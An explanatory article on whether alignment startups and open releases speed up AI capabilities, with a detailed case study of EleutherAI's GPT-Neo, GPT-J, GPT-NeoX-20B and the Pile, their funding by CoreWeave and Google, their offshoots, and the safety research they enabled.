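# Capability spillover from alignment startups' commercial products

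## What capability spillover is and why alignment startups sell products

Capability spillover is progress in what AI systems in general can do, caused by an organization whose aim was safety. The concern is mainly about alignment startups. Alignment is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. An alignment startup is a young company that gives alignment research as its main purpose and either plans to earn revenue or has taken investors' money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known company that began this way, and Conjecture and Goodfire are smaller examples. Critics argue that by building and selling AI products, these companies speed up the arrival of the systems they fear. Defenders reply that products bring in resources that charity does not, and that one small company speeds up the field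 very little.

Most of the products that alignment startups sell use large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text and that can then write, translate, summarize or answer questions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the program does with an input. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and retrain the model. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how freely developers should release advanced models, treats published weights as central to the debate on openness. A developer that wants customers but doesn't want them to copy the model keeps the weights on its own machines and offers an API, a paid or free connection through which outsiders use the model. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time and the few developers that build them.

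### Why the new groups looked to investors

Models of this kind were expensive by the standards of a research charity. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the most impressive language model, in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies researched mostly in 2022, Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in computing and the whole project, including failed attempts, $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 two years later, cost about $6 million in all.

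Grants for alignment work in 2021 and 2022 were mostly small or medium-sized, and Carol, in *Don't default to nonprofit*, describes a field that has historically relied on a small set of highly trusted grantmakers. A new group that wanted to work on large models needed capital unless it could borrow computers or its members took jobs at a developer that owned them. A nonprofit can charge its customers, as Carol notes, but it cannot legally sell shares. A company can sell shares to venture capitalists, and *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* presents this as an advantage because donations then no longer limit the organization's growth.

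Conjecture, which three founders started in London in late 2021, took this route and raised $10 million from venture capitalists, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. That is less than Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3's final training run alone, though more than Meta spent on OPT-175B. So this much funding was enough to work a step or two behind the frontier, but not at it.

Plenty of alignment research doesn't need that much money. Theoretical work costs little beyond salaries. Even *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research written as that safety organization became a company, advises theorists not to go into business.

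### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the critics' argument is this:

1. Alignment research needs money.
2. Investors have money, and they want products in return.
3. An AI product needs a capable model, or else it creates demand for the models of other companies.
4. Capable models, and demand for them, speed up the frontier.
5. The harm of that speed-up outweighs the good of the research that the product pays for.

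By this argument, the startup does more harm than good. Critics count speed as a harm because they think alignment is already behind. If more capable systems arrive a year early, researchers have a year less to learn how to control them. A new competitor can also add to race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers to move faster and less carefully because their rivals are moving fast. It can do this whatever its founders intend.

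Opponents don't dispute that research costs money or that investors want a return. The third premise is harder to avoid than it seems. A firm can sell insurance against AI failures, or software that monitors AI systems for misbehavior, without training any model. But companies buy more AI when they trust it more, so a safety product that works can raise demand for other firms' models.

The defenders' argument has a similar shape:

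1. Alignment research on capable systems needs money, compute (the processing power that training and experiments use up), feedback from users, and staff, in amounts that grants do not supply.
2. A company with a product can get all four. Investors and customers provide the money, the money buys compute, customers report what goes wrong in use, and shares in the company draw staff whom a charity could not afford.
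3. Much larger developers already drive the frontier, so the product of one more small company adds little to its speed.
4. The research that these resources make possible is worth more than that small addition costs.

The evidence on whether products deliver the four benefits is mixed enough to need separate treatment. The two sides disagree most directly on the premise about the frontier. The consulting firm AE Studio addressed that premise in its 2024 essay *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. The firm grants that the objection is reasonable and that a startup might do damage by improving algorithms, increasing demand for AI, or slowly drifting from alignment work into capability work. But it argues that orders of magnitude more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so whatever alignment startups add would be "functionally negligible". It also suggests that these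 startups may attract capital and talent that would otherwise go to firms with no interest in alignment, in which case the net addition could be smaller still.

The head count argument is decent for a startup doing typical work. It is weaker for one doing something new, because AI progress has not been proportional to the number of people working on it. Cottier counts 25 people in the core team behind GPT-3, and their result changed what two other leading developers, Google and DeepMind, chose to build. A critic can accept that most alignment startups have no effect on the frontier and still worry about the few that might.

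AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research with some probability of also advancing capabilities. This is evidence against a blanket ban but little else, because nearly any alignment research has some probability of advancing capabilities, and a researcher can reject the statement while thinking that a particular product isn't worth the risk.

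Both arguments end by weighing months of lost time against research results. The Apollo post adds a condition that both leave out, which is that what a company learns by making today's systems safe for paying customers has to carry over to the much more capable systems its founders worry about. If it does, the market rewards useful work, but otherwise the company has spent its effort on a distraction and the critics are right even if the spillover is tiny. The post's author is fairly confident that the condition holds for some products, especially software for monitoring AI systems, but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice and worries about their own motivated reasoning. That admission deserves some weight because the post accompanied Apollo's own change into a company.

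### Five paths of spillover

"Speeding up the frontier" is too vague to check against a case. An alignment startup could do it in at least five ways, which leave different kinds of evidence.

The most direct route is to release models, data or code, which saves other developers from doing the same work themselves. For models like GPT-3, Cottier of Rethink Priorities roughly estimates that publishing the full list of training settings saves someone copying the model about 8% of the compute. He also estimates that the lack of ready-made open code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective that built open models, by perhaps two months, and Meta, which had more money, by perhaps two weeks. These are his best guesses, with wide ranges around them. Cottier also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, tools and smaller models make a large model easier to build even though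 its owner never publishes the weights.

Even a startup that shares none of its technology can contribute to capability spillover if its product shows investors and imitators that there is profit to be made. The closest evidence is the history of GPT-3. Cottier ranks publicity about what the model could do as the factor that most accelerated the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but they weren't convinced that such models were useful and that making them bigger would bring predictable gains. A small company's sales figures would rarely spread as widely as news of GPT-3's research results, but a product that sells sends investors a similar signal.

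A startup that builds its product on a frontier developer's model also pays for each use, and the developer can put part of that revenue toward training its next model. A small firm's payments are slight. Cottier estimates that generating 150 million English words through OpenAI's API cost $4,000 in 2022, less than a ten-thousandth of what he thinks OpenAI spent on compute to develop GPT-3. The payments would matter only if the startup's business were very large, or if its success persuaded many others to become the developer's customers too.

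Capabilities can also spread through a startup's employees and suppliers. Cottier judges that expertise was the second-largest obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, after compute, and that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of parameters (individual weights). An alignment startup that trains such models gives its engineers this experience, which they can take to an employer with no interest in safety. A cloud provider can likewise learn to run large training jobs for a safety group and then sell the service to anyone. This kind of spillover is slow, and it is hard to trace because a departing engineer might have learned the same skills elsewhere.

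Finally, people inside the firm face pressure to train stronger models, or to help others do so, because customers prefer more capable products and investors prefer growth. The Apollo post calls the general hazard "getting pulled sideways" and gives a plausible sequence. A company sells safety evaluations, which are tests for dangerous behavior, to frontier developers. The same developers then ask for capability tests and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and they pay more for those. At each step somebody can argue that the extra income will enlarge the safety budget, and the drift is hard to notice from within because sometimes that will be true.

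### Frontier, diffusion and the counterfactual

Each path can advance the frontier, letting somebody do what nobody could do before. It can also lead to diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to people who did not have it. Critics and defenders often argue about different effects, because a release can add a great deal to diffusion and almost nothing to the frontier.

The two moved at different speeds after GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, although it did not publish the paper on it for another year. It took 23 months before Meta offered researchers the weights of a roughly equal model, and they still had to apply for access. The lag has since shrunk. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year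 behind the leading closed ones. (The comparison with 2022 is loose, since one figure concerns a single model and the other a whole class.)

Diffusion can do harm even when it doesn't advance the frontier. It gives more people the means to misuse a model, and it can add serious competitors and narrow the leader's margin, which feeds race dynamics. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish. But these effects are indirect, and anyone who claims that a release sped up the frontier needs to explain how a developer that was already ahead benefited.

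The relevant measure in either case is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier something arrives than it would have without the organization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related idea, marginal risk, for the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both compare the actual world with one in which the release did not happen, and counterfactual acceleration expresses the difference in time.

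Let *r* be the date of the release, *s* the date somebody else would have released an equal model anyway, and *b* the date a single developer would have built one itself. The release accelerates that developer by the smaller of *s* − *r* and *b* − *r*, or by zero if the developer had the capability before *r*.

In a hypothetical example, an alignment startup releases a model on January 1, and another group would have released one just as good on July 1.

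- A university laboratory that could never have afforded to train such a model gains six months.
- A company that was going to finish its own version on March 1 gains two.
- A laboratory that starts to use the model only in May gains two as well, because it would have had the other group's model in July.
- A frontier developer that has owned a better model since the previous year gains almost nothing, perhaps a few days if its engineers find something useful in the code.

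The release therefore sped up those who lacked the model by up to six months, but it would be a serious mistake to say that it brought AI forward by six months. It is also possible to underestimate a small speedup at the frontier. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the startup's product leads a frontier developer to begin its next large training run two weeks sooner. Those two weeks could matter more than a six-month gain for a hundred universities, and there would be hardly any public evidence of them.

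Nobody can observe *s* or *b* in real cases. Cottier tried to estimate something close to them for GPT-3 by asking how long another developer would have taken to discover a model with its capabilities, or the regularities of scale behind it, if OpenAI had not published. He estimated six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. That range is wide for a much-studied model, and estimates for a small startup's product will seldom be more precise.

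The same discount applies to the benefits. If another group would have released an equal model in July, safety researchers who used the January model also gained six months at most, and the startup cannot claim credit for everything they later found with it. Likewise, research funded by product revenue counts fully as a benefit only if no donor would have funded it.

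## EleutherAI's open models and the reasons given for releasing them

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build a copy of GPT-3 and give it away. It was a volunteer group that sold nothing, so it does not meet the definition of an alignment startup. It is relevant here because its members gave safety research as a main reason for releasing their models, and because two of its three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later co-founded Conjecture. It is also an example of the effects open releases can have without a sales motive.

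### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

The argument over publishing such models started in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses such as automated spam and fake news. Instead, it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter version and then a 355-million-parameter one, alongside discussions of publication norms (OpenAI, 2019).

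Leahy, then a computer science undergraduate in Munich, decided to build the full model himself. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that this took him 200 hours and €600 to €800. The processors would have been the main expense, but he got them free through a Google program that required no formal application. On June 6 he announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

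Leahy talked with OpenAI staff for an hour and remained unconvinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, then persuaded him that the precedent mattered, because someone would someday build a truly dangerous model and developers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. On June 13, Leahy (2019) announced that he would withhold his model.

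The disputed model performed poorly. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) admitted to beginner's mistakes in testing it. On one sentence-completion test, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109.5. He thought his copy was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, but he still worried that somebody could save compute by using it as a starting point for a better model. He withheld this model but left his training code online, along with a mid-sized model slightly larger than any GPT-2 that OpenAI had published by then. Anyone with enough processors could have used the code to train a stronger model.

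In August two master's students with no experience in language modeling published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that a delayed release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that many others could have done the same. OpenAI completed its staged release in November, and Leahy put his own model online a week later. The last stage of the delay probably held back very little, since OpenAI reported that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public.

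### From a joke to 20 billion parameters

A year later, Leahy jokingly suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to train something like GPT-3. Somebody replied that they should do it seriously, and they tried, using the access to Google's processors that Leahy still had from the GPT-2 project. In its history of the first year, EleutherAI (2021) admitted that the founders hadn't expected to get very far and had nothing better to do during the pandemic. It also wrote that safety research was "always a primary motivation". Different members may have had different motives, but the project seems to have started before they had fully worked out their reasons for it.

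According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Nobody had formal membership, and participants received no direct pay. The group became a nonprofit institute only in early 2023, as EleutherAI recounts on its website. By then it had made these releases:

| Release | Date | Size | Source of processors |
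|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training data) | January 1, 2021 | 825 GiB of text from 22 sources | not applicable |
| GPT-Neo | March 21, 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Google |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 9, 2022 | 20 billion parameters | CoreWeave |

The group assembled the Pile, a dataset of medical papers, program code, film subtitles and much else, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. According to Phang and colleagues, each of the language models was the largest public English model of its type when it came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly.

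EleutherAI's open models were all much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though the gap in performance was smaller than the gap in size. In tests that EleutherAI (2022) published with its announcement, GPT-NeoX-20B answered 29.0% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, against 33.4% for the largest GPT-3 model. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

In a 2022 interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy called compute the biggest bottleneck in building a large model, ahead of engineering and data. Google's donated processors were enough to train GPT-J but not a copy of GPT-3. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that the group estimated a copy of GPT-3 would take more than two years to train on those processors.

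CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out processors, then approached EleutherAI with an offer. Under the terms EleutherAI announced on January 2, 2021, CoreWeave would provide the processors. In return, the volunteers would thank the company prominently, produce a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. Leahy later mentioned that the volunteers also helped test and debug the new hardware.

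EleutherAI hoped to have a model like GPT-3 as soon as August 2021, but a worldwide shortage of graphics processors delayed CoreWeave's cluster. When the cluster was ready, the volunteers spent two weeks getting its network to work. The training run then crashed more than once because they forgot to clear the storage, according to EleutherAI's second retrospective. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the cluster as twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 processors each, or 96 in all. The model the group trained on it had about a ninth of the parameters they had aimed for.

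Google and CoreWeave were the most important donors for these models. Phang and colleagues also thank Stability AI, Lambda Labs, the hosting service The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman.

CoreWeave had a commercial interest in the result. In a press release a week before anyone could download the weights, CoreWeave (2022) offered GPT-NeoX-20B through GooseAI, a paid service it partly owned. EleutherAI had agreed to publish the weights in its deal with CoreWeave, and it published its full reasons for doing so five months later. That timing is a reason to check its defense with some care, although the volunteers said they had planned to publish the weights anyway, and a decision can be right even if the written defense comes later.

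### The case for release

In a short June 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI said it was "quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society on balance.

#### Safety research needs the weights

EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society would be scaled-up versions of 2021's models. If so, researchers could learn about future systems by studying existing ones, and should do so before such models became dangerous. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, requires access to the model itself. Some of this work also requires larger models, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. EleutherAI cited the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Black and colleagues later found that GPT-NeoX-20B gained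 far more from five worked examples than other models of similar size did.

Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that the plan was arbitrage. Training a large model is extremely expensive, but experiments on the finished model cost orders of magnitude less. One group could therefore pay for the training once and let many poorer laboratories do research they could not otherwise afford.

This is the group's best argument, but it justifies giving the weights only to safety researchers, and EleutherAI gave them to everybody when it could have sent them to selected laboratories. A defender would answer that selection tends to exclude people without credentials or connections, whom the group most wanted to help. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the engineers behind GPT-NeoX-20B, became curious about the group while he still lacked access to OpenAI's API, and he wrote that he first focused on AI safety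 because of it, though he is only one case. There is also slight evidence on the other side. EleutherAI promised partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B, which are useful for studying how models learn, to anyone who asked, but it had received no serious requests by the time of its second retrospective.

The group also had to show that the release was safe, and its evidence was that GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe. This is decent evidence that a smaller copy wouldn't run out of control by itself, but much weaker evidence about misuse, because most GPT-3 users never had access to its weights.

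#### Over 99% of the damage came from the GPT-3 paper

EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published the paper. Readers learned from it that building such a model took only known methods and a lot of money. Leahy likes to compare this with the atomic bomb, quoting a saying that its only secret was that it was possible. OpenAI had estimated its own lead at about six months at best.

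Nobody measured the 99% figure, and whether it is roughly right depends on who could not have built GPT-3 alone. It is close to true for frontier developers, since a company like DeepMind, which already had a better model, Gopher, stood to gain little from a model one-ninth the size of GPT-3.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about diffusion. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that in 2020 only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build large models, all of them at large corporations, and that by 2022 there were perhaps a few hundred. Nearly everyone else could get a large model only if someone gave them one.

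EleutherAI answered by also assuming that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage, and it thought that nobody could keep the technology from them anyway. Its argument depends heavily on harm being this concentrated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organizations can build a model of this kind and 100,000 people would misuse a downloaded one. For the downloaders to cause less than 1% of the total harm, the average organization would have to do roughly 100,000 times as much harm as the average downloader.

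That might be true of state propaganda, though even there, Leahy told VentureBeat, someone who wants extremist text would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm. The claim is hard to believe of spam or fraud, where many small operators each do a little damage. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous people have the most money, but a free download would matter to a malicious group without a supercomputer.

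The post also argues that if volunteers on the internet can build a model of GPT-3's size in their free time, almost anyone can. But the volunteers' largest model in June 2021 had 6 billion parameters, and they never trained one as large as GPT-3. They also had free processors from Google, and CoreWeave had promised them a cluster because they would publish the result, a deal that fraudsters could not have made.

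#### Well-funded actors cannot be stopped

EleutherAI argued that secrecy was futile and cited six other large-model projects as evidence, including Google's Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Later events supported its general argument. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in February 2022. By the end of that year it was tied for sixth, and the largest public model matched GPT-3 in size.

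Wu Dao, one of the projects EleutherAI cited as proof that others would build such models anyway, may have used EleutherAI's own data. A CoreWeave press release named it among the models trained on the Pile. This probably changes the conclusion very little, since Leahy considers data a minor obstacle.

EleutherAI applied the same reasoning to disinformation. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had solved the problem of faked photographs by banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation. It also argued that people building defenses need to study the models, and that "security through obscurity" does not protect people for long.

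EleutherAI overstated this point, because even a temporary delay may be useful if somebody works on defenses in the meantime. Leahy had accepted this in 2019, when he wrote that developers should normally postpone a release if they need more time to evaluate it.

#### A far larger model would stay private

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. The group had no prospect of training a model that large, so the promise did not restrict it in practice. The promise also left unclear whether the group would release a model with, for example, a trillion parameters.

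The reasoning does suggest a more useful rule, which is to publish only what others have already built and used for some time. Leahy has since described EleutherAI's policy in roughly those terms, writing that under his leadership it released nothing that would push the frontier and delayed or withheld some discoveries for this reason. The models on the list fit the rule, since all were far smaller than GPT-3. But the limit rises whenever a leading developer builds a larger model, so the next size down becomes eligible for release whether or not anyone has learned to control it.

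By 2022 Leahy sounded less certain than the post. He told the Open Source Initiative that the optimists had "somewhat of an upper hand" on the language models of the day, and that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea".

### The objections: control and staging

Some alignment researchers objected to the group's open structure as much as to its models. Several, including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open collective would be hard to control. Anyone could join the server and read almost every channel, and any member could start a project. Phang and colleagues write that the group seriously considered the effects of its major releases but could not examine all of its discussions in the same way, and relied on community norms instead. They also worry that outsiders can take ideas from the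 server and that better-resourced industry laboratories can carry them out faster. They treat this mainly as a problem of credit, but it is also a direct form of capability spillover, from the group's conversations to frontier laboratories.

An episode from July 2021 illustrates the warning. On July 19 OpenAI released several image-generating models. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because they could not produce anything outside a fixed set of categories. Six days later a member of the collective, under the name RiversHaveWings, published a method that used them to make pictures from written descriptions. EleutherAI recounts this with evident pride. The collective was not strictly to blame, since a lone programmer could have found the same method, but it had made nobody responsible for asking whether to publish.

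Critics also complained that the group never tried a staged release to vetted researchers. It could have first given each model's weights to a few dozen safety researchers, waited some months to see what they found, and then decided whether to release the weights publicly. Even some critics who found the case for release plausible considered this an avoidable mistake. Staging would have kept much of the research benefit and supported the norm that Leahy had tried to uphold in 2019 by withholding a far weaker model.

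A staged release might not have achieved much. Vetting takes steady administrative work, and EleutherAI had trouble getting volunteers to finish even the work they had signed up for. A single leak would have ended the experiment, and the history of GPT-2 suggested that others might publish a copy before the last stage. The delay would probably have been short or leaky, but even that would have done the group little harm. EleutherAI did delay GPT-NeoX-20B by seven days to thank the donors of its compute, and GooseAI's users got early access to the model.

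## What EleutherAI's releases sped up and what research they made possible

GooseAI sold access to GPT-NeoX-20B for a week before anyone could download the model. It was a joint venture between CoreWeave and Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, a subscription storytelling service. In an announcement reprinted in EleutherAI's history of the period, Sid Black joked that the volunteers had "memed" GooseAI into existence. The service competed on price, and CoreWeave told developers they could save over 70% by changing two lines of code. CoreWeave's launch post, *NLP-as-a-Service*, puts the saving at 70% in one paragraph and 50% in another.

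Anlatan already had paying customers for NovelAI, a service built on EleutherAI's work. NovelAI's storytelling model, Sigurd, was GPT-J trained further on novels and short stories. CoreWeave quotes NovelAI's chief executive, Eren Doğan, as saying that moving to CoreWeave's machines tripled the service's speed and cut its cloud costs by 75%.

CoreWeave and Anlatan gave writers and small firms cheap access to models weaker than GPT-3. This spread existing capabilities, but it is hard to see how it sped up frontier development. Some of the money customers paid the two companies would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, so the direct effect on frontier budgets may even have been slightly negative.

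The skills people gained along the way are a more plausible route for spillover. Wes Brown, an engineer with a background in high-performance computing, found GPT-Neo while looking for AI storytelling programs and got it running on a small Nvidia board. He then worked on NovelAI's servers, helped CoreWeave with the network for training GPT-NeoX-20B, and later designed GooseAI's infrastructure. He described this as a career shift into machine learning. One engineer doesn't advance frontier AI on his own, but his employer later became a supplier to frontier AI developers.

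### How much of CoreWeave's turn to AI was EleutherAI's doing?

*An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion* (Goldman, 2024) reported that CoreWeave raised $1.1 billion at a $19 billion valuation in May 2024. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue that year, and many of OpenAI's models have been trained and run in its data centers. If EleutherAI, a volunteer project with safety motives, turned CoreWeave from a cryptocurrency miner into a supplier of AI computing on this scale, that would be a larger spillover than any GPT-NeoX-20B could produce by itself.

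The accounts of CoreWeave's founders mostly suggest otherwise. In Odd Lots' *Here Are the Actual Mechanics Behind Powering AI*, a 2023 interview, co-founder Brannin McBee said that CoreWeave switched in 2019 from consumer graphics cards to buying only enterprise ones. It spent about four years writing the software for a cloud service and had AI customers by 2021. Albergotti (2025), in *Despite CoreWeave’s relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI*, also dates the move into AI data centers to 2019, before EleutherAI was founded in July 2020.

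Another co-founder, Brian Venturo, remembers a different beginning. In Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, he recalled an acquaintance asking for processors on behalf of a friend who ran a text adventure game. The game needed them for inference (running a trained model), and CoreWeave learned from the request that small AI companies could not get as many processors as they wanted.

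None of these accounts of the change mentions EleutherAI. That is weak evidence by itself against EleutherAI's influence, since founders of a company worth billions have reasons to credit their own foresight rather than a group of online volunteers. Chief executive Michael Intrator did admit to Goldman that the founders had no idea what the AI market would become, but he argued that nobody else did either.

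EleutherAI probably mattered more for what CoreWeave learned to build. Inference for a game can run on separate machines, but training a large model requires many processors to exchange data constantly. CoreWeave used a fast Nvidia network called InfiniBand for this. EleutherAI says CoreWeave was building the 2021 cluster for EleutherAI's project. CoreWeave says it built the cluster for distributed training and "partnered closely" with the volunteers, and calls this an investment in the AI community. On either account, the volunteers were early users of the type of cluster that later became CoreWeave's main business.

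By 2023, McBee told Odd Lots, clients typically asked for 16,000 processors in one network, which takes 48,000 connections and over 500 miles of fiber-optic cable. These orders were about 170 times as large as EleutherAI's 96-processor cluster. Practice on the small cluster must have helped somewhat, though many of the hard problems appear only at the larger scale.

CoreWeave also had demand from elsewhere. Microsoft hired it to supply computing for OpenAI, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Nvidia decided to invest after its chief executive questioned CoreWeave's founders for an hour and a half. On this record, EleutherAI at most gave CoreWeave a trial run and some publicity, perhaps saving it a few months of learning. Those months would not have sped up OpenAI by the same amount, because Microsoft could have rented processors elsewhere or waited for its own. One industry analyst told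 Goldman that Microsoft had used CoreWeave only to cover a short-term shortage.

### Where the volunteers went

After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, most of EleutherAI's leaders left for paid work. Stella Biderman, who later rebuilt the group as an institute, concluded that it was very hard to keep unpaid volunteers while training them in skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. She was describing the employee path of spillover, in which people take skills they learned at one organization to another.

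Some people from EleutherAI went to Conjecture to work on alignment. According to EleutherAI, Ben Wang joined OpenAI to do language model research, and Leo Gao joined to continue his alignment research. Most of those with experience in text-to-image generation went to Stability AI, which became famous for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Stability AI is the offshoot that critics of EleutherAI mention most. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on the EleutherAI server and recruited much of his first team there. The company raised $100 million, and it credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and its StableLM language model in April 2023. Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people going to Stability and the alignment people to Conjecture. Critics argue that adding another company aiming at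 general AI made race dynamics worse, and that Stability's open releases would make any future moratorium harder to enforce.

The charge is stronger for image generation than for language modeling, where the volunteers were copying a model that others had built long before. Their image-generation methods were close to the best public ones and needed tens of thousands fewer processor-hours to train than systems like OpenAI's DALL-E, though the pictures were worse. EleutherAI now lists Stable Diffusion among the projects its members "seeded or contributed to". So the group plausibly brought cheap image generation forward by some months. But several groups were publishing improvements at the time, sometimes three in a week, which limits how much any one of them sped up progress. Even Stability's critics conceded in 2023 that it had made few algorithmic advances. Image generators can also do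 harm through faked pictures without bringing more capable general systems closer.

EleutherAI's relationship with Stability also helped its safety work. Stability supplied much of the group's computing and employed some of its key staff until the nonprofit could employ them itself. EleutherAI credits this support with helping to revive its research in late 2022.

Louis Castricato started CarperAI, another offshoot, in spring 2022 because nobody was building an open equivalent of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. CarperAI released trlX, a free software library for RLHF, and within eight months it had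 13 full-time staff and over 40 volunteers.

RLHF is hard to classify as only alignment or only capabilities work. It trains a model to do what its users want, which makes it alignment research by most definitions and also makes the model much easier to sell. CarperAI wanted every university and industry laboratory to have it. OpenAI already did, so CarperAI's trlX library helped the laboratories that were behind. The library saved work for academic groups studying how RLHF fails, and startups that wanted to sell a chatbot could use the same code.

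### Who trained on the Pile

Larger companies used the Pile, EleutherAI's training dataset, than used EleutherAI's models. In the GooseAI press release, CoreWeave named three systems besides Wu Dao as trained on the Pile: Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21; a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic; and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia. CoreWeave was advertising a model trained on the same data, so its list needs independent confirmation. The evidence is better for Meta, whose own description of OPT-175B lists a subset of the Pile among the model's training data.

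These users had engineers and money, and could have assembled a dataset themselves. EleutherAI built the Pile without funding, which suggests that a company could have done the same at little cost. Ben Cottier guessed that EleutherAI lost four weeks on GPT-NeoX-20B because no suitable dataset or processing code existed, with a 90% range of one to ten weeks. A similar volunteer group that started after the Pile came out would have saved about that much time. Cottier thought the Pile might have saved Meta more than a week, but he wasn't sure, since borrowed data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves.

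EleutherAI's volunteers came closer to the language frontier by accident when they trained GPT-NeoX-20B. They had planned to stop at the end of the Pile, after about 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), as much as GPT-3 trained on. But the model was still improving, so they started through the data again and stopped at 400 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B therefore trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. A few months later, DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" result, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. EleutherAI says that it was "completely by happenstance" the first to train a model at the ratio DeepMind recommended.

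This hinted at a real advance, and the spillover would have been serious if the volunteers had understood it and published it first. They say they had no way of knowing what they had found. DeepMind reached the result through its own experiments, so the volunteers' work probably didn't speed it up. Still, it shows that a group a step behind the leaders in size can stumble on something the leaders have not yet published.

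### What safety researchers did with the models

EleutherAI's releases also made possible research that needed a model's weights. The best-known example on GPT-J is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method from Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues for finding and changing the facts a language model has stored. They took a prompt about, for example, the city where a landmark stands, and scrambled the model's internal representation of the landmark so that it could no longer answer. Then they restored the original internal values one location at a time to find which ones brought back the right answer. These locations were mostly in the middle layers, and the researchers could make the model give a different city by rewriting part of a single layer.

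The team could not have done any of this through an API that returns only text. But it also ran its experiments on the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had published in 2019. GPT-J let the team check that the finding held in a model four times the size, which was useful, but the paper could have existed without EleutherAI. GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models also became common tools at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, and in Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley.

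The tuned lens began as a project inside EleutherAI. An earlier technique, the logit lens, feeds a model's internal state from a middle layer directly to the output stage to show which word the model would pick if it stopped there. The results are often unreliable because early layers encode information differently from late ones. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small conversion step for each layer that puts its state into a form the output stage can use. Researchers can then see how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Three people developed the idea in early 2022, one of whom left to start a company, and the work remained unfinished until Nora Belrose completed it with the safety nonprofit FAR AI and academics in Boston and Toronto. The study covered models of up to 20 billion parameters, including EleutherAI's largest, which in this case served the purpose the group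 had given for releasing it.

Pythia, released in December 2022, was EleutherAI's first set of models designed mainly for this kind of research. The models range from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI also published copies saved at many points in training and a record of the order of the training data. Researchers can therefore study when a model memorizes a passage, whether larger models memorize it sooner, or how often a name has to appear before the model can give facts about that person. EleutherAI reports that within a week of the release, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written in about them.

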